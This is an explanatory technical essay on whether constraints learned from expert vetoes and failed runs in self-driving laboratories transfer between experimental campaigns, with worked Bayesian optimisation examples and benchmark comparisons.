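# Whether constraints learned from vetoes transfer across experimental campaigns and settings

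## Vetoes, learned constraints and what it means for them to transfer

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment, such as a robot arm, a set of pumps feeding a reactor, or a furnace with an automatic loader, with an algorithm that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle as representing current knowledge, selecting an experiment, turning it into a protocol, running it, analysing the data, updating the model and starting again. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reviews several examples, including a search for conditions that make carbon nanotubes grow fast. The software adjusted four settings (ethylene pressure, hydrogen pressure, water vapour and temperature) and found good conditions within about 100 experiments. A campaign is a series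 of experiments like this one, run towards one goal with a fixed set of adjustable settings.

Scientists often review the experiments an algorithm proposes, and they may veto one by rejecting it before anyone runs it. A failed run is an experiment that goes ahead but gives no usable measurement. Both vetoes and failed runs indicate which experiments the algorithm should avoid, so a laboratory that has collected a few hundred of them has good reason to reuse them. The difficulty is that the next campaign may involve a different solvent, reactor or chemist. The earlier campaign, which supplies the data, is called the source campaign, and the new one is the target campaign.

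Human judgement takes enough time to make the reuse attractive. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. Human judgement is also useful, at least early on. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) summarises a study by Shields and colleagues that compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists on the yield of one type of reaction. The chemists achieved 15% higher yield over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Both examples concern choosing experiments, so they support the case for learning from vetoes only indirectly.

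### Bayesian optimisation in a small example

Most self-driving laboratories plan with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each experiment using a probabilistic model fitted to the results so far. This model, called the surrogate, predicts the result at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function then uses these predictions to score each candidate experiment, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest score.

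In a hypothetical campaign, a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction in the solvent tetrahydrofuran (THF), and the only adjustable setting is the temperature of the heating bath. One run at 40 °C gave a yield of 62%. The algorithm must now choose whether to repeat 40 °C, try 50 °C or try 70 °C.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value and its uncertainty at untried settings from their similarity to tried ones. A function called the kernel measures the similarity. For a single setting, a common choice is

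$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ fixes how much the yield can vary overall and the length scale $l$ fixes how far one can move before two runs stop resembling each other. Let $m$ be the yield expected before any data, $\mathbf{y}$ the results so far, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between the completed runs, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the list of kernel values between a candidate $x$ and those runs, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. The predictive mean and variance are then

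$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The prediction is the baseline $m$ plus a weighted sum of the past results' deviations from it. Runs similar to the candidate get more weight, and the inverted matrix keeps two near-identical runs from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. The uncertainty starts at its full width and shrinks as the laboratory does more runs similar to the candidate.

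Suppose the baseline is 50%, the overall standard deviation 20 percentage points, the length scale 10 °C and the noise 5 points. To score the candidates, take expected improvement, the average amount by which a run would beat the best result so far:

$$EI(x) = (\mu(x)-y_{best})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-y_{best}}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution.

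| Bath temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 61.3% | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 °C | 56.9% | 16.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 70 °C | 50.1% | 20.0 points | 3.4 points |

The algorithm picks 50 °C, where the predicted yield is lower than at 40 °C but much more uncertain, so the actual yield could be higher. If yields keep rising with temperature, the algorithm will propose higher temperatures in later rounds until it reaches 70 °C. THF boils at 66 °C, which the model does not take into account, so the chemist vetoes the proposal.

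The variance formula does not include the measured yields, so once the kernel is fixed, the variance falls wherever the laboratory has done runs, whether or not those results still apply under new conditions. The kernel also compares only the settings included in its inputs. If the solvent is not among them, the model treats a run in THF at 60 °C and a run in water at 60 °C as the same experiment.

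### Evidence from vetoes, failed runs and safety readings

A boundary can be a feasibility constraint, beyond which an experiment cannot be carried out or measured, or a safety constraint, beyond which it endangers people or equipment. The boiling point of THF can be either, depending on the vessel. At that temperature, the solvent escapes from an open flask and makes the run useless, while heating it in a sealed vessel not built for pressure is hazardous.

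The veto at 70 °C shows that the chemist did not want the run that day, but not what the run would have produced. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for the experiments a person let through. The reason for a veto is usually missing from the record too, and there are many possible reasons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, separate feasibility limits (solubility, or the viscosity a pipetting system can handle) from safety and compliance rules, and both from budget limits on material, time and instrument access. A chemist can reject a proposal for any of these reasons with the same click.

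Software tends to obscure the difference further. In *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) extended their optimiser to respect limits known in advance. The user supplies one function that marks any settings as feasible or infeasible, whether because of physical limits, safety concerns or researcher preference. This design is sensible for a single campaign, since the optimiser needs only to distinguish allowed settings from forbidden ones. But it discards the reason for each limit, which researchers would need when deciding which limits to keep for reuse.

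Some laboratories collect expert input in a milder form than vetoes. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (2024) studies a loop in which an expert occasionally states preferences and the experiments continue without waiting for them. Unlike a veto, a preference can steer the search without ruling out any experiment.

A failed run differs from a veto because somebody tried the settings. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list typical cases in materials work: the target phase does not form, a film peels off, a device short-circuits, or the analysis returns no number. The laboratory then knows that these settings gave nothing usable on this equipment on this occasion, but not how far past the limit they were. A bath one degree too hot and a bath thirty degrees too hot can leave the same blank entry, so a model has to locate the limit from the pattern of successes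 and blanks, usually with a classifier that estimates the probability of success at each setting. Failed runs are also a poor way to learn a safety constraint, because each one is an accident that the constraint is meant to prevent.

A measured safety value, such as the temperature inside the reactor, gives a distance. Suppose the reaction releases heat, so that the mixture runs hotter than the bath. A Gaussian process fitted to thermocouple readings predicts 58 °C inside the flask for a bath at 50 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. With the limit at 66 °C, the probability of staying below it is

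$$P(T \le 66) = \Phi\left(\frac{66-58}{5}\right) = \Phi(1.6) \approx 0.945$$

Every safe run contributes to this estimate, including runs that stayed far from the limit, which is a large advantage over a yes-or-no label. But a thermocouple measures temperature only where it sits, so it can miss a hot region elsewhere in the vessel, and it doesn't detect other hazards, such as gas building up. People also had to choose the 66 °C limit, because the temperature data alone doesn't determine how hot is too hot.

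### Negative results, invalid measurements and equipment faults

A blank or a zero in the record can have several causes, each with different consequences for the next experiment. In a scientific negative result, the equipment delivered the reagents, the detector worked and no product formed. In an invalid measurement, product may well have formed, but the reading cannot be trusted. In an equipment fault, the intended experiment never took place. Even a completed command is weak evidence that the intended experiment took place. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science in Space* that a pump may carry out its command while the delivered volume remains unknown, and a spectrometer may return data from the wrong target.

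Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, propose that each trial carry one of five statuses. Applied to the THF campaign, they would work like this:

| Status | Example | What the laboratory can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid positive | The detector reads a yield of 62% | How yield depends on temperature |
| Valid negative | Correct delivery, working detector, no product | The reaction does not work at these settings |
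| Censored | The protocol can report the yield only as a range, such as below 2% | A bound on the yield |
| Inconclusive | The detector saturates | Little about yield until someone repeats the measurement |
| Execution failure | The pump delivers no reagent | How reliable the pump is |

The simplest way to handle failures ignores these distinctions. Floor padding, which Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe, gives each failed experiment the worst valid score seen so far, so that the optimiser moves away from it. It worked well when Wakabayashi and other colleagues grew films of the magnetic oxide SrRuO₃. In 35 growth runs, they reached the highest transport quality reported for strained films of that kind. The padded failures there were syntheses that had not formed the material, so a low score correctly steered the search away from those conditions. The review advises more care when the measurement,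 analysis or equipment failed, because a missing value then does not indicate a poor material. Xu and colleagues object more broadly that scoring every failure low confuses whether a reaction works with whether the laboratory managed to run it. They add that dropping the failures does not solve the problem, because the remaining runs are then a selected sample.

Suppose that a worn seal stopped the pump in three runs out of five during the week when the THF campaign reached 60 °C. A model that treats all failures alike will learn a limit near 60 °C only because the seal happened to fail that week, and the limit will carry over when the data are reused in a laboratory with a different pump. But if the pump stopped because hot THF had formed vapour in the line, the temperature caused the fault, and discarding those runs as equipment trouble throws away a real feasibility constraint. Someone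 therefore has to record whether the settings caused the failure, in addition to labelling it an "equipment fault".

Xu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how transfer can fail. A machine is commanded to dispense 200 µL. Half the time it delivers 200 µL and the reaction works; the other half it delivers 188 µL and the reaction fails. A model that knows only the command correctly estimates a success rate of one half for that machine, but the true rate would be 1 on a machine that always delivers 200 µL and 0 on one that always delivers 188 µL. More runs on the first machine would not reveal this unless someone weighed what it dispensed. With those measurements, the model can separate the chemistry, which transfers to other machines, from the dispenser's reliability, which is specific to each machine.

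### What can change between campaigns

Three quantities help to define transfer. Let $q(x)$ be how often the algorithm proposes settings $x$, let $c(x)$ be whether those settings are in fact acceptable, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the person in charge rejects them. A model trained on vetoes estimates $r$, and is accurate only where $q$ is large, but its user usually wants to know $c$. Any of the three can change between the source and target campaigns, and each change requires a largely different remedy.

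**The proposals change but the boundary does not.** The chemist keeps the solvent, the reactor and the rules, but now wants the fastest reaction instead of the cleanest. Most proposals in the source campaign were between 20 and 50 °C, while most in the target campaign are between 55 and 70 °C. THF still boils at 66 °C. More source data can help here if they come from temperatures close to the new proposals. With a length scale of 10 °C, the correlation between two settings 30 °C apart is about 0.01, so another hundred runs at 30 °C would barely change the prediction at 60 °C, whereas ten runs between 55 and 65 °C would make it much more precise.

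Knowing the form of the relationship can replace some of those data. Kobayashi and colleagues, whose work Wakabayashi and Otsuka review, had six semiconductor films with band-gap wavelengths between 1120 and 1163 nm and wanted one within 10 nm of 1180 nm. They assumed that composition varies roughly linearly with gas flow and used a Gaussian process to correct the errors. The next film came out at 1175 nm. They were predicting a material property rather than a safety limit, but they faced the same difficulty, since they were working with a familiar system at settings outside the old range.

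**The boundary itself moves.** Replacing THF with water raises the temperature ceiling from 66 to 100 °C, an example Hickman and colleagues use to show why one temperature range cannot serve all solvents. More THF data then do harm, because every run, relevant or not, lowers the model's predicted variance and so reinforces the 66 °C limit. Data from campaigns in several solvents would help if combined with a descriptor, a measured or computed property such as the boiling point, that captures how the solvents differ. A few runs in water would also help, perhaps combined with the THF runs in a multi-task model, which estimates how closely two campaigns are related.

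The boundary can move even when nobody swaps a solvent. Chen and colleagues note that instruments drift, reagents age and ambient conditions vary. Wakabayashi and Otsuka add changes of precursor lot, calibration and chamber history, and suggest repeating a few reference conditions to check whether old and new observations are still comparable. They also report that methods that allow for drift have rarely been demonstrated systematically in self-driving materials laboratories. A laboratory that applies last year's limits is therefore assuming that they still hold, and few have tested that assumption.

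**The reason for a veto may no longer apply.** This can happen even when the solvent, reactor and boundary stay the same. For example, a chemist in the source campaign might reject every run longer than eight hours because another group has booked the reactor for the night. If the target campaign has a reactor to itself, a model trained on those vetoes will still avoid slow reactions unnecessarily. Learned vetoes also become outdated when a budget grows, a safety officer revises the rules or a more cautious colleague takes over. Collecting more vetoes from the first chemist would only describe her old timetable more exactly. The new team needs either the reason for each rejection or new rejections made under its own rules. An archive covering several chemists and sets of rules could also help if it records who made each decision and under which rule. Without those records, disagreements between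 the chemists look like noise.

A laboratory seldom knows in advance which of these changes it faces, and two or three can occur together. The practical safeguard is to compare the results with those of a search that doesn't use the old data. In another case from Wakabayashi and Otsuka's review, Hwang and Iwasaki searched for alloys that stay magnetic at high temperature. Training first on magnetic moment data sped up the early search. Training first on spin polarisation alone made it worse than starting from scratch, which is called negative transfer. Both properties are magnetic and look like reasonable sources beforehand. Wakabayashi and Otsuka also find that the field still lacks convincing experimental demonstrations of Gaussian processes carrying their prior assumptions from one materials campaign to the next.

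### Blocking acceptable experiments and permitting dangerous ones

A transferred constraint can wrongly block an acceptable experiment or permit a dangerous one. "Worse performance" is too coarse a measure to distinguish these errors.

Transferring temperature limits between the two solvents produces both errors. If the model applies the THF limit of 66 °C to a water campaign that could have used 10 to 100 °C, it blocks more than a third of the range. If it applies the water limit to a THF campaign, it permits temperatures up to 34 °C above THF's boiling point.

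Wrongly allowing a dangerous run is easier to detect than wrongly blocking a safe one, because the dangerous run will sooner or later produce a reading, a burst seal or an injury, while the blocked run produces no data. If the best yield in water lies at 85 °C and the constraint blocks that temperature, the laboratory will report a lower yield as the optimum. Nobody runs the blocked experiments, so no result can correct the model. A transferred constraint can therefore appear flawless when judged by accidents alone, even though it keeps the laboratory from finding the best yield.

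A laboratory usually runs an experiment only if the model's probability that it is acceptable exceeds a threshold. Safe versions of Bayesian optimisation set this threshold high and search only within the resulting safe set. The 50 °C bath from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.945, passes a threshold of 0.9 but fails one of 0.99. Raising the threshold allows fewer dangerous experiments but blocks more acceptable ones, which is often worthwhile within one campaign.

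Requiring a high probability of safety gives much less protection when the boundary has moved. Suppose a model from the water campaign predicts 80 °C inside the vessel, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. If the limit is water's boiling point, 100 °C, the probability of safety is $\Phi(4)$, or about 0.99997, and the proposal passes any threshold that a laboratory is likely to set. But if the new campaign uses THF, which boils at 66 °C, the predicted temperature is 14 °C past boiling. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise laboratories to impose known safety limits directly, as hard restrictions on the search, and to keep learned boundaries for what is uncertain. Limits that no handbook lists are harder to handle than boiling points, because the old vetoes and failed runs may be all that the new campaign has to start from.

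## Learning a boundary within one campaign from failed runs and expert rejections

What a new campaign can reuse depends on what the model learned in the old one. One recent method learns from failed runs, and another learns from an expert who accepts or rejects proposals. Neither uses data from an earlier campaign, so they show what a learned boundary consists of before any attempt to transfer it.

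### A classifier trained on failed runs

Hickman's 2022 optimiser handled limits that a user can write down in advance. In *Anubis*, Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025) addressed limits that nobody knows until experiments start failing. The only feedback from a failed run is that it failed, and failed syntheses, unstable products and equipment breakdowns all get the same label. They assume that failures are inconvenient rather than catastrophic, and leave dangerous experiments to safe Bayesian optimisation.

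Anubis fits two models. A Gaussian process predicts the objective, such as yield, from the successful runs. A second one, the classifier, uses every run, labelled 1 for success and 0 for failure. A Gaussian process can output any number, including negative ones, so it cannot represent a probability directly. The classifier therefore models a hidden value $h(x)$ and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A common choice is

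$$P(\text{success}\mid h(x)) = S(h(x)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h(x)}}$$

A hidden value of 0 gives a 0.5 probability of success, a value of 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. In the THF campaign with an open flask, successes at 40 and 50 °C would raise the hidden value around those temperatures, and failures at 70 and 75 °C would lower it around those. The boundary is the temperature between 50 and 70 °C where the hidden value crosses zero.

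The software cannot observe $h$ directly, so it infers it from the labels. Ordinary Gaussian process regression has an exact formula for this, but there is none when a Gaussian process is combined with a sigmoid. Anubis therefore uses variational inference, which searches for the Gaussian distribution closest to the true distribution of $h$ given the labels. It also summarises the runs with a set of representative settings, called inducing points, to keep the computation manageable as data accumulate.

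To predict an untried setting, the classifier averages the sigmoid over all the hidden values that remain plausible there:

$$P(\text{feasible}\mid x) = \int S(h)\, q(h\mid x)\, dh$$

where $q(h\mid x)$ is the fitted distribution of the hidden value at $x$. If its mean is 2 and there is almost no uncertainty, the result is 0.88. With a standard deviation of 3, it falls to roughly 0.7. Far from every run, the hidden value returns to whatever the model assumed at the start, and if that was zero, the probability returns to exactly 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 can therefore mean that half of similar runs failed, or that nobody has tried anything similar. Anyone reusing the classifier elsewhere would need to distinguish the two, and the probability alone does not.

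### Turning the probability into a choice of experiment

Let $\alpha(x)$ be the usual acquisition score, which takes no account of feasibility. Hickman and colleagues compare three ways of combining it with the classifier:

- **Weighting** multiplies the score by the probability of success.
- **Thresholding** considers only settings whose probability of success exceeds a chosen value $t$, and takes the best score among them.
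- **Interpolation** uses the weighted average $(1-c^t)\,\alpha(x) + c^t\, P(\text{feasible}\mid x)$, where $c$ is the fraction of runs that have failed so far. The more failures there have been, the more feasibility counts.

In the first and third rules, Hickman and colleagues cap the probability of success at 0.5. They found that without the cap, the search often got stuck in regions where success was almost certain. With the cap, a setting that is almost certain to work has no advantage over one that is just more likely than not to work.

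Suppose that four of the first ten runs in the THF campaign have failed, and three bath temperatures are under consideration:

| Bath temperature | Score without feasibility | Probability of success | Weighting | Interpolation, $t=1$ | Interpolation, $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 60 °C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 70 °C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

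Weighting picks 60 °C. A threshold of 0.2 permits all three temperatures, so the laboratory runs 70 °C, while a threshold of 0.5 leads to 60 °C and one of 0.8 to 50 °C. Interpolation picks 70 °C with $t=1$ and 60 °C with $t=0.5$. (The paper describes a larger $t$ as the more cautious setting for interpolation, but its formula works the other way: $c$ is below 1, so raising $t$ reduces the weight on feasibility.)

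The same classifier can thus lead to three different experiments. A laboratory chooses the rule and threshold according to how much it minds a failure, which depends on its budget and equipment. A second laboratory that received the classifier would have to choose its own.

The comparison also includes simpler strategies that need no classifier, such as floor padding, which gives every failure a low score, and ignoring failures altogether. Floor padding had the fewest failures on three of four artificial test surfaces with continuous settings, at 3% to 8% of runs. But it searched less efficiently than the better classifier-based rules, because the low scores spread to neighbouring settings. This slows the search most when the optimum is close to the region that fails. On one surface with discrete options, floor padding tried 82.5% of them before finding the best, compared with 3.3% for ignoring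 failures. Thresholding at 0.5 was nearly as slow there, at 76.4%, so using a classifier does not by itself prevent a search from avoiding good settings.

### Perovskites and kinase inhibitors

Hickman and colleagues also built two benchmarks from published chemistry data. They ran each strategy 100 times on each benchmark, and each "experiment" was a lookup of a stored answer.

The first benchmark concerns halide perovskites, a family of materials for solar cells. Körbel and colleagues had used computers to screen 1,276 combinations of 11 molecular cations, 29 metals and 4 halogens. Only 111 passed their stability filters, so about 91% count as failures. The task was to find one of the seven stable materials with both a suitable band gap, which determines the light a material absorbs, and a low effective mass, which lets charge move easily.

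The task in the second benchmark was to find the most potent of 270 possible drug candidates that block BCR-Abl, a protein targeted in the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Desai and colleagues had defined the candidates by pairing 10 templates with 27 alkynes. They tried to make 96 of them and obtained 71. Hickman and colleagues used a separate machine-learning model to predict whether chemists could make the other 174 and how potent they would be. About 21% of the molecules in the completed dataset count as failures.

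The table gives the average share of candidates tried before success and the share of those trials that failed. The failure counts come from multiplying the reported averages, so they are approximate.

| Strategy | Perovskites tried | Failure rate | Failures | Inhibitors tried | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.6% | 89.7% | 156 | 50.4% | 26.7% | 36 |
| Ignore failures | 8.9% | 86.9% | 99 | 7.6% | 32.8% | 7 |
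| Floor padding | 4.2% | 80.4% | 43 | 11.9% | 25.4% | 8 |
| Weighting | 5.0% | 85.4% | 54 | 8.0% | 27.6% | 6 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 4.1% | 74.8% | 39 | 10.9% | 27.8% | 8 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 5.8% | 78.5% | 58 | 16.2% | 19.9% | 9 |
| Interpolation, $t=2$ | 3.9% | 78.3% | 39 | 10.3% | 27.7% | 8 |

On the perovskites, learning from failures clearly helped. Thresholding at 0.5 took less than half as many trials as ignoring failures. But floor padding did almost as well as the best classifier-based rules, and the differences in their trial counts are within the reported standard errors. The paper says that thresholding at 0.5 avoided about 180 failed experiments compared with ignoring failures. That figure is 14% of all 1,276 candidates, but the searches stopped long before trying them all. The averages imply that thresholding avoided about 60 failures compared with ignoring failures, and only about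 four compared with floor padding.

On the inhibitors, the search that ignored failures found the best molecule fastest. The most cautious rule, thresholding at 0.8, had the lowest failure rate but needed twice as many trials, so it had slightly more failures in total. In a harder version of the task, which required finding all 13 molecules with the best trade-offs against three proteins, the 0.8 threshold led to about 24 failures, compared with 42 when failures were ignored, but needed about 70 more trials.

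Hickman and colleagues recommend cautious rules where most candidates fail, but the perovskite results don't fit that advice well, since the 0.8 threshold did worse than 0.5 on both measures. Their suggestion to use historical data or expert knowledge to estimate what fraction of candidates will fail, and to choose a rule accordingly, is more useful for a new campaign. This is a modest form of transfer because it carries over only the estimated failure rate, not a boundary.

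Both benchmarks are limited as evidence about real laboratories. Perovskite stability was calculated, so it doesn't reflect the effects of pumps, operators or reagent batches. For the inhibitors, another model predicted almost two-thirds of the feasibility labels. In cross-validation, that model ranked a molecule chemists could make above one they could not about 75% of the time. The comparison between strategies is still fair because all of them faced the same labels, but the boundary they learned is partly artificial.

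In *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) fit such a boundary with neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, training several from different starting points and averaging their predictions. They argue that a Gaussian process tends to make boundaries too smooth, and that precision matters because the best design often lies right at the limit. An aircraft wing, for example, should be as light as possible without breaking. In the real-world benchmarks they analysed, the optimum always lay on the boundary, though they add that it may lie well inside limits that users impose. If they are right about physical limits, even a slightly overcautious boundary from an earlier campaign could exclude the best experiment in the next.

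### Learning from accept-or-reject labels

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, study a loop in which an expert looks at a proposed experiment and accepts or rejects it. They describe the expert's opinion with a hidden function $g(x)$ and use the same sigmoid as above:

$$P(\text{reject}\mid x) = S(g(x))$$

A positive $g$ means that rejection is more likely than acceptance, the opposite of the sign convention in the feasibility classifier. The formula allows for inconsistent rejections, since at $g=-3$ the expert still rejects about 5% of the time.

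The larger difference is that Xu and colleagues treat $g$ as the expert's belief about the objective, so a rejection means the expert doubts the result will be good. They state that they do not treat $g$ as a constraint the search must satisfy, because experts can be wrong.

They also avoid a Gaussian process classifier here, since its uncertainty is hard to bound rigorously. Their software keeps every sufficiently smooth function that explains the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. At any setting, the lowest and highest values among these functions give a range for $g$. The range is wide with few labels and narrows as the expert provides more.

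Suppose the aim is to minimise an objective $f$, and let $\underline{f}$ and $\underline{g}$ be the lowest plausible values of the two functions. Each round then works as follows:

1. The software finds two candidates. The ordinary one minimises $\underline{f}(x)$, as a standard search would. The expert-guided one minimises $\underline{f}(x)+\lambda\,\underline{g}(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for likely rejection.
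2. The guided candidate must pass two checks. It must still have a chance of being the optimum, and the uncertainty about $f$ at the ordinary candidate must be no more than $\eta$ times the uncertainty at the guided one. The default for $\eta$ is 3. If either check fails, the laboratory runs the ordinary candidate without consulting the expert.
3. If the guided candidate passes but the range for $g$ is still wide, the expert labels it. After a rejection, the software updates its model of the expert and starts the round again.
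4. If the expert accepts the candidate, or the range for $g$ is already narrow, the laboratory runs it.

The penalty weight also changes during the campaign. It rises when even the lowest plausible $g$ at the guided candidate indicates rejection, and falls otherwise.

### What the two guarantees cover

Xu and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. Even if the expert deliberately gives bad advice, total regret (the gap between each result and the best possible one, summed over the campaign) grows no faster than in a standard search. It can still be larger by a constant factor, which increases with $\eta$.

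The uncertainty check prevents bad advice from dominating for ever. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 at the guided candidate and 5 at the ordinary one. The guided candidate passes because 5 is less than three times 2. If the laboratory keeps running experiments where the expert prefers them, the standard deviation there falls, perhaps to 1.5. The laboratory then runs the ordinary candidate instead, because 5 is more than three times 1.5.

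"No harm" therefore refers to the speed of the search, not to accidents. The ordinary candidate can lie in a region that the expert has repeatedly rejected, and the laboratory runs it without asking. If a chemist rejects a 70 °C bath because THF in a sealed vessel could burst it, this method may eventually run the experiment anyway. It may also run an experiment that the chemist rejected because a reagent is expensive, unless the objective includes that expense. Because the method protects the search from mistaken opinions about the objective, it cannot enforce a valid limit that the objective leaves out.

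Their appendix describes a stricter version that considers only settings the expert might plausibly accept. Its regret bound improves as the permitted region shrinks, but it relies on the expert being helpful. If the expert's rejections cover the true optimum, this version can permanently exclude it.

The second guarantee, called handover, is that the total number of expert labels grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of rounds that need a label falls towards zero. For a Gaussian-shaped kernel with $d$ adjustable settings, the bound on total labels grows as $(\log T)^{3(d+1)}$ after $T$ rounds. With three settings and 100 rounds, that expression is about 90 million before any constant factors, so the bound is not useful for a campaign of ordinary length. The experiments provide better evidence. In most of their tests, requests for labels levelled off well before the end,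 although they had not yet done so on one test function with five settings.

Both results assume that the expert's opinion stays fixed. Xu and colleagues tried keeping only the five most recent labels, to allow for an expert who learns during the campaign. The search improved only slightly at first, and it needed substantially more labels.

### Battery experts on familiar and unfamiliar materials

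To test the method with people, Xu and colleagues recruited four experts with postdoctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries. The test had four tasks, each with three adjustable settings, and the aim in each was to find the electrolyte that conducts ions best. The researchers fitted smooth functions to published measurements and used those functions in place of laboratory experiments.

For each task, the experts labelled 50 random compositions before seeing any results. A model fitted to those labels then supplied labels in their place, so the experts did not sit through every optimisation run. For comparison, they also chose experiments without the algorithm's help.

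The first task used a standard electrolyte, and the second replaced one of its solvents, ethylene carbonate, with methyl acetate. On both, the method outperformed a standard search and three earlier ways of using expert advice. The other two tasks involved a solid polymer composite and an ionic liquid, and on these the experts' own choices were worse than random. The method gradually reverted to a standard search and did about as well as one. *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation* (A V, Rana and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the earlier methods, which lets an expert change the algorithm's recommendation. That method had trouble converging on these two tasks. With only four experts the results are noisy, but they agree with simulations in which the researchers varied the advice from accurate to deliberately wrong.

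The experts' reasoning is at least as informative as the scores, because it shows that their understanding of the mechanism carried over to an unfamiliar solvent. None of them had used methyl acetate, but they could infer from its structure that it would be less viscous than ethylene carbonate and would dissolve the salt less effectively. They expected conductivity to peak at a salt concentration of around 1.5 M, and the true peak was at 1.35 M.

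For the polymer composite, the experts knew that ceramic particles can clump together, but misjudged where this would matter. They expected an intermediate particle size to work best and more ceramic always to help. In the data, smaller particles were always better, and an intermediate amount of ceramic was best. Another laboratory had prepared the samples, and its mixing procedure had kept the small particles from clumping, so the experts' knowledge of clumping misled them about particle size.

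### Feedback that conflicts with the objective

A different test examines what happens when an expert wants something other than the best score. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, Kristiadi and colleagues add a learned preference directly to the acquisition score:

$$\alpha_r(x) = \hat f(x) + \gamma\,\hat r(x)$$

Here $\hat f$ and $\hat r$ are random draws from the models of the objective and of the expert's preference, and $\gamma$, which was kept at 1 throughout, sets how much the preference counts. The expert was a simulation that compared pairs of settings and did not veto any.

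In the test with conflicting feedback, two artificial functions had their optimum at the origin, but the simulated expert preferred points a fixed distance away. With a 10% chance of feedback in each round, the search moved away from the optimum and towards the expert's preferred distance, and it did so more strongly when the chance was 25%.

Moving away from the origin was right if the expert disfavored settings near it because they would damage the equipment, but if the expert was mistaken, the laboratory lost the best result. The data would be identical in both cases. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest reducing $\gamma$ as measurements accumulate, which would help if the expert was mistaken but would also gradually remove a legitimate restriction.

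### What the learned models contain

The feasibility classifier and the rejection model look alike from the outside. Each takes a list of settings and returns a probability. Xu and colleagues even describe a variant of their method that multiplies expected improvement by the probability of acceptance, which has the same form as the weighting rule in Anubis. But they would need different things to stay the same in a new campaign:

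| | Feasibility classifier | Rejection model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Runs that succeeded or failed | Proposals an expert accepted or rejected |
| Hidden function | How likely a run is to work | How likely the expert is to doubt it |
| What must stay the same | The chemistry, and any equipment that caused failures | The objective, the expert's knowledge and the reasons for rejecting |

Suppose a laboratory stops looking for the electrolyte with the highest conductivity and starts looking for the cheapest one that conducts adequately. Compositions that could not be mixed before still cannot be mixed, so the feasibility classifier is still useful. But the rejection model rules out compositions that the experts considered poor conductors, and many of those may now be good choices.

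The classifier's length scales describe how quickly feasibility changes along each setting, so they could be a helpful starting point for a similar system even if the boundary has moved. The rejection model's length scales would help less, because Xu and colleagues copy them from the model of the objective instead of estimating them from the labels. The penalty weight $\lambda$ reflects how one set of labels interacted with one objective, so there is little reason to reuse it.

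Xu and colleagues' method sometimes runs experiments in regions that the expert rejected, which helps anyone hoping to reuse those rejections by showing whether some of them were justified. A strict veto provides no such evidence. Running these experiments helps only where a wrong guess is harmless, and it tests whether the expert was right about the objective, not whether an experiment was too expensive or inconvenient. Such reasons are often hard to recover afterwards because, as *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes, expert intuition is often tacit and depends on context.

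### Named reagents and descriptors

How a model represents its materials limits where it can make predictions. The simplest representation gives each reagent its own yes-or-no column. A classifier trained in this form on two solvents, THF and water, has no column for a third, such as dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO). Adding one does not help much, because the representation makes DMSO equally different from THF and water and so doesn't show which it resembles.

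Descriptors remove that obstacle. The perovskite benchmark represents each composition with 14 numbers, including the electronegativity of the metal and the size and dipole moment of the organic cation. The inhibitor benchmark uses 34, half for the template and half for the alkyne. A classifier built on these numbers can return a probability for a metal or an alkyne outside the original list, provided someone can calculate its descriptors.

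The quality of that probability depends on the descriptors. Suppose a model learns maximum temperatures for water (100 °C) and THF (66 °C), and describes each solvent by its boiling point. It can correctly place the limit for DMSO, which boils at 189 °C, near that temperature. If the only descriptor is instead molecular weight, which is 18 for water and 72 for THF, a straight line through those two points puts the limit for DMSO, with a molecular weight of 78, at about 62 °C. Molecular weight is a spurious correlate, a feature that happened to track the limit in the source campaign without causing it. Both models fit the original data perfectly, so only data from a third solvent would distinguish them.

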